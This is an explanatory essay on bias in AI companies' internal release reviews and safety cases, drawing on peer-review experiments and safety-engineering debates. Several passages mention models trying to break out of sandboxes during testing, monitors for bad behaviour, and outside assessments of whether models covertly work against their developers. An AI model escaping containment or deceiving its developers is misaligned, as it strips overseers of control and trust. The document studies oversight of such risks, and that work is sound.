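# Bias in internal review of AI releases and safety cases

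## How AI companies review releases and safety cases

Companies that build the most capable AI systems review a new model before they train it further, let their own staff use it or release it to the public. In this process, called a release review, one group gathers evidence that the model is safe enough and argues for going ahead. Another group questions the argument and gives a verdict. As in any review of colleagues' work, the verdict may depend on who presents the evidence and how hard they argue, as well as on the evidence.

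Scientific journals and conferences have also dealt with bias in review for decades, and some hide authors' names from reviewers. Other organisations ask each reviewer to answer set questions in writing before any discussion. Whether either remedy would help an AI company depends first on how its reviews work, which outsiders only partly know.

### What a safety case contains

Such a review increasingly centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) give the history in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, developers used to show that a system was safe by showing that it followed specific design rules. After a run of accidents between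 the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave developers no reason to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into four parts: the objective (their term for the claim), the argument, the evidence and the scope. Their worked example concerns a trillion-parameter language model that anyone with a free online account can use.

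- Claim: the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million.
- Argument: the model is not capable enough to cause harm on that scale, even if it tries. The case splits this into a list of dangerous abilities and argues that the model lacks each one.
- Evidence: test results with the scripts that produced them, reports from outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave, a record of how experts chose the list of abilities, and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release.
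- Scope: the case holds for this form of access, with an allowance for about a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools. Past that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. A careful reviewer would look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, or the step that supports it, may fail. An obvious one here is that the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, in which case its failure on the tests does not support the claim that it lacks the ability. OpenAI accepts this point about its own tests. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do later.

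The scope of a safety case gives whoever writes it a good deal of power, because it settles which dangers the reviewers will discuss. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes the first step of safety engineering as drawing a boundary around the system. If the designer draws it too tightly, the argument leaves out some risks. If the designer draws it too widely, the case has to cover things nobody at the company controls. Engineers also usually argue about intended use under stated conditions and leave out deliberate abuse, an omission that is hard to defend for a chatbot open to the public.

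AI companies are better known for their safety frameworks than for safety cases. A framework is a company-wide plan that lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and promises safeguards once a model crosses one. A safety case concerns a single system. According to Buhl and colleagues, it must show that the developer followed its framework and also explain why following the framework makes the risk acceptable. The second requirement is harder to meet, because a developer can follow a badly chosen plan in full and still leave the risk too high.

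### What a release review decides

A review can let a model proceed, delay it until engineers add safeguards, or stop it altogether. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless further measures reduce that risk. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, along with the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasoning.

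Reviewers have to judge different things at different stages of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one to the next. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model inside sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments with no live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, customers get access to it. During research, the company cannot yet count on the model to behave as intended, so the case for continuing has to depend mostly on whether the sandbox can contain the model and whether monitors would notice bad behaviour. OpenAI tests the sandbox by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once the model has wider access, the case depends more on its alignment, meaning its tendency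 to act as its developers intend, and on controls in the product around it.

These reviews depend mostly on judgment rather than test scores. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold as "a holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, including how robust the tests were. The company adds that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high enough score on them does not prove that it has. This seems like the right way to treat weak tests, but it also gives a persuasive or eminent presenter (the person or team that puts the case to the reviewers) more room to influence the decision than a fixed pass mark would.

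### Who writes, reviews and decides at OpenAI

OpenAI has separate arrangements for training a model and for deploying one, and the training rules are newer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

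The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that, under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers should review the safety case for a training run and each should be able to veto the run. These reviewers include the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The senior managers in charge of the run should also be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and the company should count both in their performance reviews. OpenAI has begun to apply the guidelines and expects to revise them.

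Individual vetoes make a presenter's job harder, because winning over the most sympathetic reviewer is no longer enough. But in this scheme the research lead is both responsible for the run and able to veto it, and a veto adds little protection if its holder wants the run to go ahead. The accountability rule also requires the company to record whose safety case each one is, since the case counts in that manager's performance review. The company could withhold the name from reviewers until they have reached a view, but they would often guess it, because only a few senior people are in charge of the handful of large runs.

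The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, lists the guidelines' headings in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, including "Dissents (pre-mortems)". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain how it happened, which lets them voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. How well this works when the presenter is senior depends on details such as whether people write alone and whether their objections reach the reviewers unedited. Neither thezvi's list nor IT之家's report includes a rule that authors' names be hidden or that reviewers write their verdicts separately before they confer. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that more than one level of management has the power to stop a run.

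The September guidelines apply to training. The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that they do not extend to internal or external deployment.

The fullest account of roles in deployment decisions is an older one, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Under it, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different departments recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group works from two documents. A Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the design of the protections and how well they work. The group then judges how much risk remains and advises the leadership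 on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

That summary specifies who recommends and who decides, but not who presents the two reports, whether members of the group record a view before they meet, how a member's reasons for disagreeing are handled, or whether members know who wrote what they are reading. The November 2026 account is even less definite about the group's role. In it, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. This wording lets someone choose which determinations go to the group, and a presenter who had a say in that choice could influence the outcome before any review began. The arrangements may also change soon, since OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

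A procedure for dissent also depends on whether staff feel safe using it, and at OpenAI that is in dispute. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned the company's oversight bodies that the three researchers' dismissal in autumn 2026 had left former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them over their handling of sensitive information, not for raising concerns.

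### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the clearest public information is about which bodies get involved when the stakes are high. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, compares the three companies' policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it then stood, called for something close to a safety case on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company was to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate misalignment risks and explained how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. High-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

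Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 with one built around published Risk Reports, so the 2025 rule indicates how the company has thought about escalation but does not establish who signs off now. When a report is published, people outside the company who do not work for its author can look for defeaters in it. However, they see it only in the form the company chose to publish.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds, levels of capability at which the company must draw up a response plan. According to the 2025 comparison, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review and approve the plan, and the framework gives three examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. These councils both advise and decide, whereas OpenAI's 2025 arrangement gave those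 jobs to separate groups. Combining the jobs removes a step at which a reviewer's concerns could get lost, but it also removes a second review by people who did not hear the presenter make the case.

The escalation rule and the list of councils identify bodies but don't describe how people act inside them, which is what matters for assessing bias. Neither source covers who speaks for the model, whether members write down a judgement before they hear each other, what happens to a dissenting member's reasons, or whether anyone reads a case without knowing whose it is.

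### Reviewers from outside

Buhl and colleagues describe the usual reviewer of a safety case as an independent third party. AI companies were late to adopt this kind of review. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared three companies' policies in an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three expressed an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards, which is far short of a procedure.

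In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, though not to categories such as model architectures, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI describing the first assessments as "complementing our safety cases".

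In Apollo's assessment, a team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers, that hard testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These resemble the top-level claims of a safety case, with an outsider checking the supporting evidence.

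OpenAI still controls much of what outside assessors see. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects access to deepen.

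According to thezvi, Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This disclosure is useful because readers can take the missing evidence into account.

### Standing, advocacy and the reviewer's own interest

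People who say a review was biased may mean any of three things, and fixing one may not fix the others. Suppose a team wants to release a model and argues that its filters reliably block requests for help with biological weapons.

Standing is the presenter's rank, reputation or influence in the organisation. It has changed the verdict if reviewers pass the chief scientist's case for the filters but would have sent the same case back to a new engineer. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because the fact that a scientist's last five cases held up is evidence about the sixth. Status bias is only the effect of standing beyond its value as evidence of the case's quality.

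Advocacy is arguing for a wanted verdict, including by choosing which evidence to show and how to frame it. A new engineer can do this as well as a chief scientist can. Suppose a team tried forty ways to get around the filters and three worked. Its presentation might open with the thirty-seven attempts that failed and list the three that worked under future work. Hiding the presenter's name would not change that framing. A safety case is always advocacy to some degree, since its author sets out to reach a particular conclusion. Reviewers can accept this as long as they also see the evidence against that conclusion.

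A reviewer's interest is what they personally stand to gain or lose from a release. A reviewer may own shares in the company, lead a team that is waiting for the model, or report to someone who has promised a launch date. Such a reviewer might pass a weak case even if it came from a stranger and was badly argued. Reporting lines matter because they can create this kind of interest. In July 2026, OpenAI put safety and research under one new vice president as its head of safety left, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The following month, the Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved the Preparedness team, which tested whether its models could aid biological or cyber attacks, and spread the work across other groups, according to Goryachev (2026). These changes don't show that anyone altered a verdict, but they could put the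 people who judge safety closer to the people who want the model finished.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, predicts that this kind of pressure will lead to dangerous models being released "with a stamp of approval". He thinks nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers will fall back on unprincipled judgement while the company pushes to continue. If he is right about the state of the science, anonymised review could have only a limited effect, because reviewers who don't know the author would be relying on the same unprincipled judgement.

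Hiding names can reduce bias caused by a person's standing, but it does very little about other biases. Limiting the influence of a presenter's advocacy requires other measures, such as set questions that the presenter cannot avoid and giving reviewers their own access to the raw results. If reviewers have an interest in the outcome, the company has to change who reviews or what they gain from it.

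### Why most of the evidence comes from other fields

Searches found no published trial of anonymised release review at an AI company, though a company may have run one without publishing the results. METR's experience suggests this can easily happen. Hindustan Times reported that, after an earlier pilot at OpenAI, METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share.

Ordinary release decisions cannot replace a controlled trial for detecting bias. A company makes few of them, each about a different model, and nobody submits the same safety case under two names. A chief scientist who presents a case may also have the best evidence, the most practised argument and an audience that already wants the release. If the case passes, the record does not show whether the reason was the presenter's rank or one of these other factors. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether the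 verdict was correct, because the absence of a disaster so far may be due to luck.

Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, even in the industries that invented them, and that the nature of the risk makes such evidence difficult to produce. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but critics argue that they create a false sense of assurance because an adequate case is very hard to write and review.

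Scientific peer review is a better setting for studying how authors' names affect reviewers. A large conference handles thousands of submissions in a few months, and its organisers can assign reviewers at random, show the authors' names to only some of them, and compare the scores.

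## Why a presenter's standing or advocacy can change a verdict

An experiment that hides authors' names can measure how much a name changes a score, but it can't always show why, which matters to a company that wants to fix its reviews. A reviewer who passes a chief scientist's case more readily than a stranger's may be making good use of a track record, may have skimmed the appendix, or may have found a problem and decided not to mention it. A presenter's advocacy starts to influence the verdict before the reviewer opens the document, because the presenter's team has already chosen which tests to run and which results to include.

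### Reputation used as evidence of quality

No reviewer has time to check every step of a long safety case, so a presenter's track record can be useful evidence. Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine it with the review's findings.

A case is sound if its evidence and argument support its claim. A system can be safe even if its case is unsound. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an email thread among safety engineers, pointed out that some systems turn out to be safe even though the argument for their safety was badly flawed. Suppose that 90% of the cases from a trusted presenter are sound, compared with 60% of the cases from an unknown one. Reviewers find no flaw in 90% of sound cases and raise false alarms about the other 10%. They also miss the flaws in 40% of unsound cases. The company approves a case only if the probability that it is sound is at least 0.95.

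Of 100 cases from the trusted presenter, 90 are sound and 10 are unsound. Reviewers find no flaw in 81 of the sound cases and 4 of the unsound ones, so a case with a clean review has a probability of 81/85, or about 0.95, of being sound. Of 100 cases from the unknown presenter, 60 are sound and 40 are unsound. Reviewers find no flaw in 54 of the sound cases and 16 of the unsound ones, so the probability is 54/70, or about 0.77. When reviewers do the same work on a case from each presenter and find no flaw in either, only the trusted presenter's case passes.

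That isn't status bias if the percentages are right, though it may look unfair. The unknown presenter can still reach the bar with more evidence. If separate teams reviewed the case independently, three clean reviews would bring it to about 0.94, and a fourth would take it past 0.95.

### Less searching when the reviewer trusts the author

The value of a clean review depends on how likely a flawed case was to fail. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for more rigorous safety arguments, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) state the general rule that evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its negation. They compare P(e | c), the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, with P(e | not c), the probability if it is false. The logarithm of their ratio is a measure of the weight of evidence that dates back to Turing and Good's codebreaking work in the Second World War.

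Bloomfield and Rushby's own example is a method that engineers use to judge whether test results are correct. The engineers validated it extensively on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, that validation is no evidence of how well the method handles the new ones, however strong it sounds.

In the invented example, a clean review is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely for a sound case as for an unsound one. Suppose the trusted presenter's name leads reviewers to accept a summary instead of checking the raw logs, and they then find no flaw in 80% of unsound cases. The ratio drops to 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so a clean review provides hardly any evidence that the case is sound.

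| Presenter and review | Sound cases found clean, per 100 submitted | Unsound cases found clean, per 100 submitted | Probability that a clean case is sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted, full review | 81 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Unknown, full review | 54 | 16 | 0.77 |
| Trusted, lighter review | 81 | 8 | 0.91 |

The trusted presenter's case now rates about 0.91 and should fail. It will probably pass anyway, because a reviewer who doesn't notice that they searched less will treat the clean result as if it came from a full review and arrive at 0.95. That reviewer has counted trust twice, first in the 90% starting figure, which was legitimate, and again by letting the presenter's name substitute for part of the search. A light review is not a mistake if the reviewer knows it was light and gives the lower figure.

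Small amounts of leniency by a reviewer also add up over a long argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through part of a safety case arguing that a model could not cause serious harm through cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, a reviewer needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, assuming they were independent. If trust in the case's author leads the reviewer to rate every component one percentage point too high, the confidence warranted in the whole is about 89%.

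Lighter review also distorts the track record that produced the trust. Suppose 60% of each of two presenters' cases are sound, but reviewers search the first presenter's cases fully for flaws and the second's only lightly. On the numbers above, 70 of every 100 cases from the first presenter will pass, compared with 86 from the second. Anyone who judges the two by how often their cases pass will conclude that the second is more reliable, and may search that presenter's cases even less next time.

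The 80% figure is a guess, and how much less carefully reviewers check a trusted author's work would have to be measured. Trials that hide authors' names can't fully answer this, because most record the reviewer's score but not how carefully the reviewer checked.

### Rank and the cost of dissent

A junior reviewer may defer to a vice president whose past cases were mediocre. Barrett and colleagues include authority bias and groupthink among the biases they expect to affect AI safety cases, and they offer a checklist for catching them. To catch authority bias, a team checks whether it has included judgements from lesser-known experts. In their example, a well-argued paper that hardly anyone had cited makes a team less confident in a method for drawing out a model's hidden abilities. To catch groupthink, the team checks whether it has a challenger who constantly looks for weaknesses in the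 argument.

Barrett and colleagues took these biases from general psychology and did not measure them in AI companies. Their checklist's item on authority covers whose work a team relies on, rather than whether a reviewer gives way to a senior colleague in a meeting. It seems reasonable to expect the same tendency in review meetings, but the checklist doesn't show how strong it is.

Deference and fear can both keep a reviewer silent. A deferential reviewer notices a possible gap and assumes that the chief scientist must have already thought of it. The habit survives because the assumption is often right. A frightened reviewer is convinced that the gap is real but keeps quiet because objecting could hurt them. Everyone will know who was responsible if the objection delays a launch, but probably nobody will find out if it prevents an accident, because a prevented accident looks the same as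 a false alarm. The disputed warning by Korbak, Wang and Balesni about their former colleagues at OpenAI describes this kind of fear.

Hiding the presenter's name could reduce deference, provided that reviewers can't guess it. It would do much less to reduce fear, because a reviewer who knows that the leadership wants the model released has reason to stay quiet whoever wrote the case. Protecting reviewers would help more, for instance by keeping their names off their objections.

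Either kind of silence can make a panel look more certain than it is. Three independent clean reviews would raise the unknown presenter's case from 0.6 to about 0.94. If two of the three reviewers just went along with the first, the company has evidence from only one review, and the right figure is still 0.77. The minutes would record three approvals in both situations.

### Motivated reasoning by the presenter

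The presenter can also be sincerely wrong. Barrett and colleagues call writing a safety case an example of motivated reasoning. Psychologists distinguish reasoning that aims at an accurate judgement from reasoning that aims at a particular conclusion. A developer who writes a safety case for its own model risks doing the second, because the task is to demonstrate that the model is safe.

One result is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that fit one's existing beliefs. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a team that wants to show that its model is bad at hacking. The team can't test real attacks, so it uses substitute tasks, and it may choose ones that are unlikely to reveal the dangerous ability. If the substitute is particularly difficult, the model fails, and the team includes the failure in the safety case as evidence of safety. Nobody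 has lied, but a reviewer who sees only the score can't tell that the model would have succeeded at an easier task.

Barrett and colleagues propose a division of labour, which they call the dialectical method, instead of trying to make developers neutral. The developers argue as strongly as they can for safety, and other people are explicitly assigned to find flaws. The team first attacks its own argument, then the company appoints internal experts who did not work on the case to review it, and finally outsiders review it. After each round, the team revises the case and records any doubts it could not resolve. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a criminal trial, where a defence lawyer's one-sidedness does no harm because the prosecutor is equally one-sided.

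The comparison with a trial depends on the two sides being roughly matched, and inside a company they usually won't be. The team that built the model knows it best, controls the data and may have months to prepare. A challenger may have only a week, and may need the presenter's goodwill to get promoted. Barrett and colleagues claim only that the opposing biases cancel out or at least correct each other "to a substantial degree", and even that seems optimistic unless the challengers have comparable time, access and protection.

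A review that found that a missile defence system was at risk of launching by accident is cited as evidence that outside challenge works. Someone involved credited the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, appears to describe the same review. Leveson reports that a "non-advocate" assessment found so many ways for the system to launch inadvertently that deployment and testing stopped for six months. But she mainly credits a new method of analysis, and argues that standard techniques could not have found many of these scenarios. So the episode is good evidence that a fresh review can find serious faults, but weaker evidence that this one found them because the reviewers were independent.

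### Selective evidence

Leveson claims in her slides that an advocate can always produce evidence that something is safe, whether or not it is.

Suppose a team runs five independent safety tests on an unsafe model, and the model passes each test with probability 0.3. The chance that it fails all five is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the team will have at least one pass to show about 83% of the time. With ten tests, the figure rises to about 97%. Real tests often overlap, and a model that fails one may be more likely to fail the others, which would lower these numbers. But companies can run far more than ten tests.

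Suppose a safe model would pass each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. If the reviewers had picked one test in advance and the model passed it, that result would be three times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. A reviewer who started with a 0.6 probability that the model was safe would be right to move to about 0.82. If the presenter instead ran all five tests and showed one pass, the reviewer should consider how often a presenter could find a pass to show. This would be possible almost always for a safe model and 83% of the time for an unsafe one. Having a pass to show is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely for a safe model, and the reviewer should move from 0.6 to about 0.64.

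The missing results can matter far more than the one on the slide. If the reviewers learned that the model had passed one test and failed four, they would have a set of results that an unsafe model is about 800 times as likely to produce as a safe one.

Removing the presenter's name changes none of these figures. Anonymity could even do harm if reviewers had learned that a particular team tends to leave out bad results but could no longer tell when they were reading its work. Reviewers need the number of tests the team ran and all of the results, including those from tests abandoned halfway. Results from abandoned tests matter because a team can select results without meaning to. An engineer who expects a pass will look hard for a bug in a test that the model fails and may not look for one in a test that it passes.

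### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Presenters of all kinds select evidence, but Leveson thinks the problem is worse with safety cases than with other ways of approving a system. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defined a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe, and on that definition the author knows the conclusion before starting. In her slides, she argues that people who set out to prove a system safe will focus on the evidence that it is, and that regulators should therefore not certify safety on the basis of an argument for it.

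In *NYTimes*, an email thread among engineers about a newspaper opinion piece on industrial accidents, Leveson (2014) argued that reviewers suffer from the same confirmation bias as the people who write safety cases. If so, review does not correct the bias and may add to it. She also doubted that regulators could find people able to judge every kind of argument a company might make. A European regulator had told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so they accepted companies' probability calculations. She asked how he could know whether those calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer.

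She also worried about time and staff. By her figures, Norway had about 100 specialists checking 105 offshore oil installations in 2014, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. A reviewer with a workload like the American one has little choice but to rely on the company's reputation and on how good the argument sounds.

Leveson prefers rules that prescribe what a developer must do, because a developer following a required process can't choose which information to hand over. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, objected in the same thread that any regulatory system is open to confirmation bias, since the developer always supplies the evidence and "facts can be selective". He added that beautiful test paperwork often has no bearing on whether the test was any good, and asked her for a real example of prescriptive rules doing better.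 Leveson repeated that a required process involves no selection and did not continue the discussion.

A fixed list of tests, with every result reported, would block the trick in the five-test example, but it would not stop a team from running a required test half-heartedly. Prescriptive rules also depend on knowing which tests matter, and Leveson's argument for them relies on historical precedent. Frontier AI developers have very little precedent to draw on, whereas civil aviation has decades of it.

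Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate North Sea oil platforms for a decade, responded to Leveson's 2011 paper in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepted that confirmation bias is a real problem for safety cases, and argued that this is why Britain and Australia put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator, whose role her paper hardly addressed. He had helped develop the safety case system he was defending, so he was not a neutral judge, but his answer is specific. It is less reassuring for an AI company's internal review, because he was relying on a separate body with its own status and well-paid experts, while colleagues on a release panel work for the same company as the presenter.

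Leveson and Wilkinson also disagreed about outcomes. Leveson claimed in her paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. Accident rates probably can't settle the disagreement. Leveson herself warned in the email thread that linking different countries' accident rates to their styles of regulation is "dicey at best" because so much else differs. Comparisons between industries have the same weakness.

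Other defenders of safety cases disagree about how much of the criticism to accept. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* knew of companies that submitted the same case for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases, and saw no sign of systematic bias in how assessors handled them. This is one person's impression, but that person had worked with the assessors. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, reject some criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development, but they consider the criticism about confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

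The timing that Habli and colleagues mention is a current concern in AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, the researcher Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for frontier AI for their bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, but they agree that much current work on AI instead treats the case as a justification written once the model is finished. By then the company has spent the money and the team wants a release, so motivated reasoning is probably strongest at that point.

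Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern when people build a case in support of a system. They think good external reviewers help but usually arrive late and only occasionally, so they want the people writing the case to search for defeaters from the start and record how they dealt with each one. One technique is to write a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. This gives a reviewer something to compare with the presenter's version, and whoever writes it has a reason to look for the four failed tests. Feakins and colleagues are less enthusiastic about the related proposal to review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, because authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them.

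### When a track record should count

Reviewers still have reason to consider who wrote a case, as the first invented example shows. Suppose that the trusted and the unknown presenter each submit 100 cases and the company hides their names. A reviewer must then start from the average probability that a case is sound, 0.75, and a clean review raises it to about 0.87. No case reaches the bar of 0.95, so the company turns down 81 sound cases from the trusted presenter that it would have approved before. If it lowers the bar to 0.85 so that it can release something, it approves all 155 cases with clean reviews, of which 20 are unsound. With names visible, full reviews and the original bar, it would have approved 85 cases, of which 4 were unsound.

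So hiding an informative track record can make a company both slower and less safe. But the example assumes that the 90% and 60% figures are correct and that reviewers search both presenters' work equally hard. A company would need to show that both assumptions hold.

A useful record of a presenter's past work shows whether their claims held up in later testing, outside attacks and real use. A list of approvals is a poor substitute, because lighter review can produce one even if the work is no better. Job title is weaker evidence still, because companies promote people for getting products out as well as for being right.

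The record also has to be long enough, which is hard at a company that releases a few major models a year. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate someone's success rate when starting with no opinion of them. The estimate is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of attempts plus two. A scientist whose last five cases all held up gets 6/7, or about 0.86. Reaching the 0.9 in the example takes eight successes in a row, and few people will have presented eight major safety cases whose outcomes are known.

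A presenter's past successes also need to concern the same kind of claim as the one under review. If someone has been right eight times about whether filters block dangerous requests, that is only slight evidence that they will be right about whether a much more capable model would try to deceive its developers, because the behaviour may be new and the tests for it may not work.

Even a long and relevant record should not affect how hard the reviewer looks for problems. It is safest to search the case as if a stranger had written it, write down the findings, and only then adjust for the author's record, so that trust is counted only once. If reviewers have too little time to search every case fully, they can reasonably spend less of it on authors with strong records, but they then have to report the 0.91 and accept that the case may not pass.

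## Experiments that hid authors' names in scientific and technical review

Journals, conferences and funding agencies have run several trials that showed authors' names to some reviewers and hid them from others. Very few of these trials recorded whether the reviewers found the faults in the work, which matters more in a safety review than the scores they gave.

### The same paper with and without a name

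The programme chairs of WSDM 2017, a computer science conference on web search and data mining, randomly split their reviewers into two groups. One group saw authors' names and affiliations, and the other saw neither. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, although 47 papers received only three of their four reviews (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*).

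Among reviewers who saw names, having a famous author (one with at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least 100 publications overall) multiplied a paper's odds of a positive review by 1.63. An author from a top-50 university multiplied the odds by 1.58, and one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. A multiplier of 1.63 would raise a 30% chance of a positive review to 41%, and a multiplier of 2.10 would raise it to 47%. Reviewers who saw names and those who didn't gave similar scores on average, so names affected which papers did well more than how many did. The two groups also wrote reviews of almost the same length.

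Names also affected who reviewed what at WSDM, where reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to read. Reviewers who saw names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who didn't, and they favored papers from top universities and companies. Some may have chosen a paper because they already admired its author, which makes the two groups harder to compare. A company that lets staff volunteer to review a particular team's safety case could have the same problem.

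A more serious weakness of the WSDM analysis is its measure of paper quality. To separate bias from merit, Tomkins and colleagues used the average score from the reviewers who had not seen names, but the scores of two such reviewers correlated at only 0.38. According to *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019), noise like this can make the test report a nonexistent bias at least half the time, even when analysts have set it to do so less than 5% of the time. This can happen if famous authors write better papers, because a noisy score picks up only part of the difference in quality and the analysis attributes the rest to the name. WSDM's reviewers may still have been biased, but the multipliers could be too high. The conference hid names from all its reviewers the following year.

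An experiment with a single paper avoids this difficulty, because the quality is the same in every condition. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance manuscript that two of them had written together. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent reports. In the main comparison, the invitation named nobody, and the manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

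| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

The reviewers also answered six set questions on a five-point scale, including whether the data supported the conclusions. Showing Smith's name raised the ratings on all six, so set questions alone may not keep a presenter's standing out of a review. A reviewer can reasonably expect a good paper from a laureate, but should not rely on the laureate's record to judge whether the data support the conclusions, because the reviewer can check that in the manuscript.

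The penalty for Inoua is less certain than the advantage for Smith. In another part of the experiment, some invitations to review named Smith or Inoua. Of the researchers who replied, 39% agreed to review when they saw Smith's name, compared with 31% who saw no name and 29% who saw Inoua's. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name before agreeing were milder than those who learned it later. Once Huber and colleagues allowed for this self-selection, the difference between Inoua's results and those of the anonymous version was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

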